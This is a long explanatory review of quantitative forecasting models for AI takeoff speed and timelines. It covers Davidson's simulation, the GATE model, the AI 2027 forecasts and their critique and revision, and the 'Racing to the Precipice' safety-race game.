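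The training requirement affects the length of takeoff most, followed by the gap. The next most important parameters are the penalty for doing research in parallel, the returns to software research, how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how strongly the remaining human tasks hold research back, and how far AI can compensate for less training by thinking longer. Lowering the median training requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 shortens the median takeoff to 1.7 years and moves the median date of full automation from 2043 to 2033. Takeoff is shorter because a low requirement leaves less room for a wide gap. The largest training run would also still use only a small share of the world's chips when takeoff starts, so developers could quickly increase that share.

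If the training requirement stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings full automation earlier, because AI starts to help with research sooner. Someone who expects a slow takeoff therefore has less reason to expect full automation to come late.

A gradual takeoff can still be very fast. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before the first one-year doubling starts, and Davidson's simulation is a borderline case. Its median doubling time for world output is 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, 2.4 years when it is two years away and 0.7 years when it is one year away. A rough interpolation suggests that output grows about 1.8-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling starts, just short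 of Christiano's threshold. However, these medians do not come from a single run, and Davidson thinks the growth rates are too high because the program leaves out deployment delays.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which accompanies the interactive version, gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median date of 2045. Some of the inputs now look dated, especially the one for software. In 2023 Davidson assumed that software efficiency for training such advanced AI doubled every 2.5 years, which he called conservative. His 2025 report with Eth uses a doubling time of about six months. With that figure, the simplified calculation gives three to four years to cross the gap by human investment alone, down from eight. His two models from 2025 start from full automation, so they leave out the period that this simulation covers. As Tadepalli notes, the 2026 paper with Halperin and others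 returns to modelling automation task by task.

### Objections to the takeoff simulation

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report criticises the evidence for the gap, which is probably the most important input. A wider gap would mean a slower takeoff. The reviewer argues that the gap should compare the easiest valuable task for an AI with the hardest. Progress within one field, such as the game of Go, is weak evidence for that comparison, since AI can surpass every human at Go while remaining useless at other work. The reviewer also treats several of the estimates as lower bounds. If they are, the largest should be used, and averaging them makes the gap too small. Davidson's summary derives a best guess of 10,000 from figures of about 100, about 100,000 and more than 100,000.

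Another objection points towards a faster one. The program multiplies hardware by software, so a better algorithm multiplies effective compute by the same factor at any scale. But transformers save more compute at larger scales, according to experiments that compared them with an older design called the LSTM. The reviewer extrapolates this trend from 10^24 to 10^36 operations and calculates that the gain from switching to transformers would be about 150 times larger than a constant factor would suggest. Three such advances would add a factor of several million. This assumes that the trend continues far beyond the measured range, but it shows how much the results depend on the choice to multiply hardware by software. The reviewer also thought that new methods of prompting or reasoning could bring full automation within a few years in ways that no efficiency factor captures.

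Davidson accounts for some deployment delays by narrowing the gap. The reviewer doubts that this works near a singularity. A minimum delay between inventing something and using it would rule out a singularity, much as Ord's minimum generation time would, whereas a narrower gap only shortens takeoff. The objection applies mainly to the last and fastest part of the simulation.

Replying to questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, Davidson pointed out that the production function already includes Baumol effects, since a task becomes less important to production once AI has automated it. He also argued that cognitive work can stretch scarce physical resources. In his example of making and distributing vaccines, AI systems could plan the best use of existing factories and transport, and instruct workers in real time. This suggests that the physical bottleneck is weaker than it first appears,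 but it does not establish a value for ρ.

Davidson calls his treatment of investment "hacky". Spending rises on a schedule he sets, so the program cannot show whether anyone would find the investment worthwhile.

### GATE and the choice to invest

The research organisation Epoch AI, which had programmed Davidson's model, addressed investment with its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, *GATE* (2025). In GATE, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware and research on chips and algorithms. The planner looks ahead and chooses the path that gives a representative household the highest total value of consumption, with future consumption discounted. Investment therefore depends on what the planner expects AI to produce.

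GATE has three parts. The first turns investment into effective compute, with diminishing returns to research, physical limits on chip efficiency and extra costs for building capacity too quickly. The second splits effective compute between training, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and running AI, which supplies "digital workers" for those tasks. The third combines human and digital workers with capital and natural resources to produce output, and the planner reinvests part of this output.

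Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the planner's optimal initial investment in AI in 2025 would have been about $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. By comparison, the Stargate project, then a prominent commitment to AI infrastructure, was worth $500 billion. The planner spends so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could do much of their work under full automation. Large investments therefore pay off if they bring full automation even slightly closer.

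With GATE's default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it can do about 50 to 70 percent. The CES formula helps explain why growth rises so early. GATE's default ρ is −0.65, which makes the bottleneck slightly tighter than in Davidson's model. At that value, automating 30 percent of tasks can raise the combined output of labour up to 2.5-fold if AI work is plentiful and displaced workers move to other tasks. If that increase took five years, it would amount to 20 percent growth a year, before any limit from capital.

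Potlogea and Ho themselves found the default path implausible, including its 23 percent growth in 2027. They therefore tested three additions that make investment less attractive or automation less useful:

- The planner undervalues research because some of its benefits would go to others.
- Investors think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks.
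- Workers who lose their tasks to AI do not move to other tasks. In the CES formula, this lowers the maximum gain from automating 30 percent of tasks from 2.5-fold to 1.7-fold.

With all three, growth is still 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent around full automation. Undervaluing research hardly changes initial investment, and adding investor uncertainty lowers it only to about 15 percent of world output.

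Potlogea and Ho take the contrast with actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. But the planner's choice is best only if GATE's assumptions are right, and the contrast could equally mean that investors know something the model leaves out. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge this possibility, mentioning future regulation and taxes, the cost of automating physical tasks, and investors' dislike of uncertainty.

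### GATE's limits and its reviewers

Epoch AI advises against treating the results as precise predictions in its launch post for *GATE* (2025). The model leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would raise growth. It also assumes that every task becomes automatable with enough computing power and innovation, and that AI can replace people at every task without equipment such as robots. Needing that equipment would lower growth. The *GATE* paper adds that the model omits the supply of training data and uses a fixed set of tasks, although new kinds of work may appear as old ones disappear. In its documentation, Epoch AI warns that the program can fail to find the planner's best path for some settings, and recommends changing the inputs slightly to see whether a surprising result survives.

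The economist Ben Golub praised GATE's treatment of technology but objected to its constant ρ, on which the model's bottlenecks depend. The relation between human and AI work can change during the transition, since an AI that takes over routine tasks may at first make an experienced professional more valuable and later replace or supervise her. Golub also wanted to see how taxes and subsidies would change the planner's path. He noted that private companies may invest more in AI research than is good for society, since they do not bear the full cost of the risks they create. The model's addition for undervalued research covers only underinvestment.

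The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticised GATE as too conservative. As far as he could tell, its assumptions amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people at research, which he considered a fatal flaw in a takeoff model. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was less dramatic than his median. He also found no separate account of the computing power that AI companies spend on experiments.

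Potlogea and Ho partly concede Greenblatt's point, saying that a software intelligence explosion, as people usually describe it, is impossible in GATE. Software could improve several thousandfold in a year only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000 percent. GATE is therefore better suited to studying growth driven by investment than the feedback inside an AI company, and its results are little evidence against such an explosion.

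They also argue that criticism from both sides supports moderate confidence in explosive growth (above 30 percent a year). This is a reasonable warning against near-certainty, but it does not show that GATE's errors cancel out, because nobody has measured how large the missing factors are.

### When testing sets the pace

Neither model represents the time a single experiment takes. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) focuses on this time in a simulation where an agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents choose better hypotheses, but each test takes them just as long.

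Let b be the probability that an agent picks the best available hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability q, the share of hypotheses that are productive. An agent with a higher value, b₂, then outpaces one with b₁ by a factor of

[b₂ + (1 − b₂)q] / [b₁ + (1 − b₁)q]

With b₁ = 0.1 and b₂ = 0.9, the more intelligent agent is 1.7 times as fast if half of all hypotheses are productive and 4.8 times as fast if a tenth are. As productive hypotheses become rarer, its speed advantage approaches but never exceeds b₂/b₁, which is 9 here. Even an agent that chose hypotheses perfectly would be at most ten times as fast as the less intelligent one.

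This bound follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. Since b cannot exceed 1, an agent that already chooses well a tenth of the time can improve at most tenfold. Greater intelligence cannot shorten a test in the simulation, whereas a real AI might design a quicker experiment, replace an experiment with a calculation or run many at once. In AI research, running more experiments at once takes more computing power, which Davidson treats as a possible bottleneck on software progress.

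## The forecasting models behind AI 2027 and their revision

Davidson's simulation and GATE both use the human brain as a reference point for estimating how much computing power full automation would need. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, instead extends the trend in AI systems' benchmark performance until it reaches a chosen level of ability.

### A story and a simulation

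The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional company whose AI systems take over its research and outperform people at every task by the end of 2027. The project wrote it one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises, and gave it two endings, one where OpenBrain races ahead and another where it slows down.

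The code behind AI 2027 belongs to a separate appendix and did not generate the scenario's plot. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) simulates when a leading company would first have a "superhuman coder". A company has one if it could use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The forecast assumes no catastrophe, supply disruption or deliberate slowdown.

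The AI 2027 team considered 2027 the most likely single year for superhuman AI, but their median dates were later. The median can be years later than the most likely year because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. In one version of Lifland's forecast, the most likely year is 2027 and the median is February 2029.

The story and the code share a quantity called the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would make in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments but excludes progress from additional computing power, which AI 2027 estimates is about half of the total. A multiplier of 1.5 therefore raises the overall pace by only 25 percent. In the story, OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. If research would reach its limits in five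 to ten years at the ordinary pace, it would reach them in 18 to 37 days at a multiplier of 100.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simpler of the two methods for forecasting timelines starts with the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a system from early 2025 that completed 80 percent of tasks lasting 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a median doubling time of 4.5 months for time horizons, a compromise between METR's figure of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and faster recent trends.

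Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed widely about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of working time, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80 percent interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought an AI that could do six-month projects at a real company could probably automate the company's coding. He set a higher requirement for METR's tasks because they give clearer feedback than real work and because the people who set the reference times often lacked experience with the code.

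Each forecaster also divided his probability among three shapes of growth. Lifland gave 45 percent to a constant doubling time, 45 percent to doublings that each take 10 percent less time than the last, and 10 percent to doublings that each take 10 percent more. Jurkovic gave them 50, 40 and 10 percent. A calculation from the median inputs shows that the shape makes a large difference.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months at a constant 4.5 per doubling | Months if each doubling is 10 percent shorter |
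|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic) | 9.9 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 work-years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |

Lifland's requirement is more than 80 times Jurkovic's. This difference adds 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but only 8 months if each doubling takes less time than the last.

The program then adds a median of four months for making the coder cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better systems internally than they release. It also shortens the remaining time to account for AI that helps with research along the way. With Lifland's median inputs, the program gave January 2027 if doubling times shrink and September 2028 if they stay constant. Without help from AI, the same inputs would give about mid-2028 and mid-2031.

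### Why the shrinking doublings reach infinity

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one takes 90 percent as long as the one before, the total time for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ... + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months, ten times the length of the first doubling.

| Doublings | Months elapsed | Time horizon |
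|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 29.3 | 256 hours |
| 20 | 39.5 | 131 work-years |
| 50 | 44.8 | 140 billion work-years |
| no limit | 45 | infinite |

A curve starting in March 2025 would reach an infinite horizon in December 2028, even if AI gave researchers no help. This is the finite-time singularity of the growth equations, but Lifland and Jurkovic build it into the curve instead of deriving it from a feedback loop. More generally, if each doubling takes a fraction d of the time the previous one took, the time until the horizon becomes infinite is the first doubling time divided by 1 − d.

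### Benchmarks and gaps

The second method, which Lifland trusted more, begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate when AI will reach a score of 1.5, roughly what the best person could achieve in eight hours per task. They then list what such a system would still lack and estimate how many months of progress at the 2024 pace would close each gap. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

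| Remaining gap (median, in months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Superhuman speed at low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
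| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The median of the total is somewhat higher than the sum of the medians, because any gap could turn out to be very large. The program draws the gap sizes with a positive correlation, so when one gap is hard to close, the others tend to be hard too.

Much of the disagreement concerns work without ready-made tests. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, so they might do much worse when no score is available. Lifland thought that a system capable of month-long projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback. He reached his range of 0.8 to 45 months by multiplying three guessed ranges.

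*Comments on AI 2027* raises the objection that people have often misjudged which abilities a task requires, so new gaps appear once AI has closed the old ones. It also includes the reply that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from general AI. The "anything else" row allows for undiscovered gaps, but estimates for it range from 3 to 14.7 months, and no data exist to choose between them.

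In April 2025, this method gave median forecasts of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three set their overall forecasts later than these medians, at 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively. According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch did so mainly because governments might intervene and leading companies might have setbacks or might not make superhuman coders their top priority.

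### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

A separate takeoff forecast covered what happens after the superhuman coder. Its next milestone was the superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research by itself. The last milestone was superintelligence.

For each step, the forecasters estimated how long the existing human researchers would need without AI. They then divided by a progress multiplier that rises between the two milestones. If the human-only time is N and the multiplier grows exponentially with progress from m₁ to m₂, the step takes

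N × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

In a hypothetical example, human researchers would need ten years for a step. If the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 during the step, the step takes one year. If it rises only from 2 to 4, the step takes 3.6 years. For the superhuman coder, Lifland's median multiplier was 8.5 (80 percent interval 2.5 to 40) and Jurkovic's was 5.5 (80 percent interval 2 to 20).

The takeoff forecast held computing power fixed. With its median inputs, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The forecasters based its returns parameter on their guess at how long the first step would take humans alone, so the parameter had less empirical support than the estimates that Eth and Davidson or Ho and Whitfill drew from historical data.

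### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes on internet forums as titotal published a long critique of the timelines code. It mainly criticized the built-in curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last. The forecasters had given this curve a probability of 40 to 45 percent, but offered little reason for choosing it over the many other curves that grow faster than exponentially. They had also fixed the reduction in doubling time at 10 percent, without allowing for uncertainty. One of their arguments for the curve, that companies now release new systems sooner after training them, was actually evidence against it. If older systems had waited longer for release, true progress was slower than the release dates suggest.

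The starting horizon has little effect on this curve. If AI in March 2025 could only do tasks of 15 nanoseconds, it would have needed about 36 extra doublings to reach Lifland's ten years. But the singularity would still have come after 45 months, and the ten-year horizon after 44.8 months instead of 37.

titotal also noted that even the "exponential" runs grew faster than exponentially, because the program added research speed-ups to them. Running the speed-up formula backwards implied that research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times its 2024 pace. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent in this period.

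For the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, which suggested that AI would reach a score of 1.5 in 2026, but the simulation did not use this fit. Instead, each forecaster supplied his own range of dates, and Lifland's extended to January 2031. The fit also assumed a maximum score of about 2. When titotal estimated the maximum from the data, the curve levelled off close to the current score and never reached 1.5.

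The graph published with the story did not match the code either. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15 percent easier, but the code used 10 percent. Two of the story's authors later shared updated versions of the graph. Lifland confirmed that the timelines model had not produced the graph, which he and his colleagues had intended only as a rough illustration. He then plotted simulated runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story, and agreed that the graph did not represent them. New AI systems that fell on the published curve were therefore not evidence for the model.

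To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's measurements. Both fit the past data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a few months.

### What the forecasters changed

Lifland had already revised both methods in May 2025, partly in response to suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The most important change accounted better for diminishing returns to software research, which delayed the time-horizon method's median by 13 months. Lifland also made the doublings more likely to start shrinking at longer horizons, and allowed for uncertainty about how fast they shrink. Together, the changes moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029 for the time-horizon method and from December 2028 to March 2030 for the other.

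titotal's backward run had also exposed a coding error. The program was supposed to interpolate between the part of today's multiplier above 1 and the part of the superhuman coder's multiplier above 1, but it interpolated between the whole multipliers. Halfway from 1.1 to 8.5, the two calculations give:

- intended: 1 + 0.1 × √(7.5/0.1) = 1.87
- in the code: 1.1 × √(8.5/1.1) = 3.06

The program therefore greatly overstated how much AI would help before the superhuman coder arrived. Correcting this verification error moved the median another nine months later, to November 2029. All the changes together lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 percent, according to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The project paid titotal $500 but rejected titotal's overall verdict, arguing that people have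 to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

The project kept the faster-than-exponential curve, and by December 2025 its forecasters thought they should have given it a probability of more than 45 percent, for two reasons. First, METR measures a task's length by how long it takes humans, so an AI that reliably beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such an AI, the horizon must become infinite at some point. Second, very long tasks mostly require the same general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that has learned to do a thousand-year task may need little more to do a two-thousand-year one.

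The first argument is about where the curve ends, so it is weak evidence about the next few years. The AI Futures Project concedes that the horizon could conceivably grow exponentially until AI is close to surpassing people at tasks of every length. Lifland also estimated how much easier each doubling gets without first checking what his answers implied for the model. They implied that each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30 percent less between weeks and years. By his own judgement, a constant 10 percent is therefore too aggressive at short horizons and too cautious at long ones. The project kept the formula for its simplicity and changed the median reduction to 8 percent, which puts the singularity at 12.5 times the length of the first doubling instead of ten times.

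The forecasters replied that how fast the horizon doubles should depend on how capable AI already is, so someone who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should also assume a much longer first doubling. Extending the 10 percent rule backwards to the 15-nanosecond case gives a first doubling of about 16 years. This removes the odd result, but only if the user changes both inputs together.

### The AI Futures Model

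In December 2025 the project replaced its separate timelines and takeoff forecasts with a single simulation. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages:

1. AI automates coding, ending with the automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff.
2. AI automates "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions and experiments and to learn from the results. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher.
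3. Fully automated research improves AI until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

In the first stage, the model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. It then calculates when a leading company will have that much, based on the growth of the company's computing power and staff and how much AI speeds up its research. Progress can slow if chips, money or researchers become scarce.

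The earlier timelines model counted only labour as an input to software progress, while the new one also counts the computing power that companies use for experiments. Once AI can write code almost without limit, faster coding helps less and less because there isn't enough computing power to run the code. Better research taste still helps, since it gets more out of each experiment. The takeoff therefore depends largely on how quickly taste improves.

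After full automation, an AI with better research taste picks more useful experiments, which lead to a still better AI. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more computing power or coding. The project calls this a "taste-only singularity". Whether it happens depends on how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median researcher does, how fast AI taste improves as effective compute grows, and how fast ideas get harder to find.

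With the median inputs, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last, so there is no taste-only singularity. Ten doublings would take about 26 times as long as the first. In the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, where each doubling took 0.7 times as long as the last, ten would take about 3.2 times as long as the first. But the uncertainty is large. Doublings get faster in 38 percent of the simulations, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as much as in the earlier forecast. The model also includes growth in computing power, so a takeoff can continue without a taste-only singularity.

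Most of the difference from the earlier takeoff forecast comes from how quickly AI's research taste improves. The project estimated this rate from how quickly AI has moved from ordinary to top human performance on various other measures, but it is unknown whether research taste will follow the same pattern.

With Lifland's median inputs, the new model gives a date of December 2031 for the superhuman coder. The old time-horizon method gave January 2027 when it assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. The project breaks down the difference of about five years as follows.

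| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Revised inputs, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Limits on computing power for experiments | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the revision came from 80 percent horizons growing more slowly than the old median inputs implied. Most of it came from the forecasters changing how they described AI research, so the original wide uncertainty ranges mostly reflected uncertainty within a description they later rejected.

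The forecast still depends heavily on the shape of the horizon curve. With a pure exponential and Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, the automated coder arrives in 2034, five years later than with the faster curve. If the horizon grows exponentially but doubles every four months, as recent data suggested, the automated coder arrives in 2030.

Both forecasters adjusted the model's output. Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, but he moved his overall median to mid-2032 because of possible model errors and shortages of training data. He also raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the automated coder from 43 to 60 percent, because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo kept the model's median date and widened the range on both sides.

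### The updates of 2026

The forecasts moved earlier again in April 2026. AI Productivity (2026), a news site, reports that the project's headline median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was a switch to a newer version of METR's time-horizon benchmark.

Comparisons with the original forecast need care because the milestone changed from a superhuman coder to an automated coder. An automated coder does not have to be 30 times faster or more numerous than human engineers, so it should arrive earlier.

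| Published | Milestone | Basis | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | superhuman coder | time-horizon method | August 2027 |
| April 2025 | superhuman coder | overall judgement | 2030 |
| May 2025 | superhuman coder | revised time-horizon method | February 2029 |
| December 2025 | automated coder | AI Futures Model | late 2030 |
| December 2025 | automated coder | overall judgement | mid-2032 |
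| April 2026 | automated coder | quarterly update | mid-2030 |

In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier, but the forecasters felt somewhat more confident because their evidence and model had improved. They now define an automated coder as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The update also considers revenue and "uplift" (how much AI speeds up the people who use it). Kokotajlo had argued in December that a good record of coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate than time horizons, because forecasters would not have to guess which horizon is long enough.

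### Grading the story's pace

*AI 2027* contains dates and quantities, so readers can compare its predicted pace of progress with the real one. A simple score divides the time the forecast allowed for some amount of progress by the time that progress took. A score of 100 percent means that progress is on schedule, and 50 percent means that it is taking twice as long as forecast.

Whether progress on time horizons looks slower or faster than forecast depends on the period measured. The original forecast used a doubling time of 4.5 months. In early December 2025 the forecasters estimated the longer-term doubling time at 5.5 to 6 months, which is 75 to 82 percent of the forecast pace. But the latest systems suggested a doubling time closer to 4 months, or about 113 percent of the forecast pace. This calculation also covers only one input to the model. A score for the whole scenario would have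 to weigh time horizons against revenue, computing power and research speed-ups, and no weighting is obviously right.

In a less formal assessment in December 2025, Kokotajlo still expected roughly the same sequence of events, perhaps a year or two later, but no longer expected one company to have OpenBrain's large lead. A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind.

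Accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 would support the trends the authors extrapolated, but would provide little evidence about the takeoff. The authors based those two years largely on straight-line extrapolations of computing power, algorithms and benchmark results. In the scenario, the large effects of AI on its own development begin in 2027, and the authors thought progress during that year could be up to five times slower or faster than depicted.

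Early data also barely distinguish the competing curves. Four doublings take 18 months at a constant 4.5 months each and 15.5 months if each is 10 percent shorter than the one before, and the choice of test tasks could easily account for that difference. Multiplying the story's remaining dates by a constant pace is unreliable for another reason. If AI speeds up research less than expected, the better AI that would have sped it up further also arrives later, so a small early shortfall can grow. The later AI Futures Project scenario keeps its events in 2027 but notes that many of them could unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on the speed of takeoff than on its date. In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected little new evidence about that speed over the following year.

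## The "Racing to the precipice" game and its successors

A game can derive how careful developers will be from their aims, whereas forecasting models such as the AI Futures Model don't explain this. Much of the later work on AI races builds on the game in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *AI and Society* published a journal version in 2016.

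### The rules

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect the risk, because only the winner runs its AI.

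A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, no matter who causes it. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the loss from a rival's safe win, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number µ sets how much capability matters in the race. If µ is 4, teams' capabilities can differ by up to four times as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution, so capability usually decides the race. If µ is close to 0, the team that takes the fewest precautions wins.

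### How much safety a lead allows

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and the laggard accepts defeat, the laggard's expected payoff is (1 − e)s. To win, the laggard must make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then also just below s − Δ, since that is the chance that its AI works. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

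s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level of min(1, Δ/e). The laggard's safety level is lower by exactly Δ, which makes their scores equal, and by convention the leader wins a tie. If the leader were any safer, the laggard would win.

The following results are for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity e | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Disaster risk |
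|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |

In the middle row, the laggard gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it accepts defeat and slightly less if it overtakes, so it stays behind.

When e is below 1, the game also has equilibria in which the leader chooses a safety level below Δ/e. These require the laggard to choose a safety level so low that it would regret winning, so Δ/e is the more plausible prediction.

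The leader cuts safety only because the laggard would otherwise overtake it. A lead of at least e removes the risk. If the teams are exactly tied, each can win by being slightly less safe than the other, and disaster is certain for any enmity above zero.

### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with one in which each team knows only its own capability and another in which no team knows even its own. They argue that the last case is realistic, because AI developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is.

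A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has an even chance of winning. If it cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e·s. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when e·s/µ = 1/2, so both teams choose s = µ/(2e), capped at 1 (full safety). A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), with the same cap.

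Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall disaster risk for two teams:

| Enmity e | Weight of capability µ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 19% | 23% |
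| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 5% | 12% |

Ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives. Even the strongest possible team is no safer when it knows its capability, since its safety level is then µ/(1 + e), which is never more than the µ/(2e) it would choose in ignorance. A team that knows it is weak risks little by cutting safety, because it will rarely win. A slightly stronger team then has to cut its own safety to stay ahead, and so does each stronger team in turn.

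Whether it is safer for teams to know their rivals' capabilities depends on enmity and on µ. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk is high only if the winner is weak, so every team must be weak. With n teams, the chance of this falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ. When all capabilities are public, the risk is high if the second-best team is close to the best, and the chance of this falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/µ. Public information is therefore more dangerous when µ is large and capability matters a lot. When enmity and µ are both low, public information can be safer, because a team that is behind can see how much safety it would have to give up and may prefer to let the leader win. At an enmity of e = 0.5, the risks with public and private information are equal when µ is about 1.7.

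Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five raises the risk with public information from 12 to 27 percent. But when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is large, adding teams can lower the risk. At the same values, it falls slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026)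 also finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more laboratories.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them to lower enmity, and favouring technical approaches in which skipping precautions gains little. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. In the game, keeping that promise would remove a rival when the lead is small and the danger is greatest.

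The information result is harder to turn into policy. Secrecy may lower the risk for a given level of enmity, but Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that it can also hinder trust and agreements. The teams in their game choose once and cannot respond to what they see. When firms can respond, as in Fudenberg and Koh's game, secrecy can make restraint harder.

### When the better team can lose

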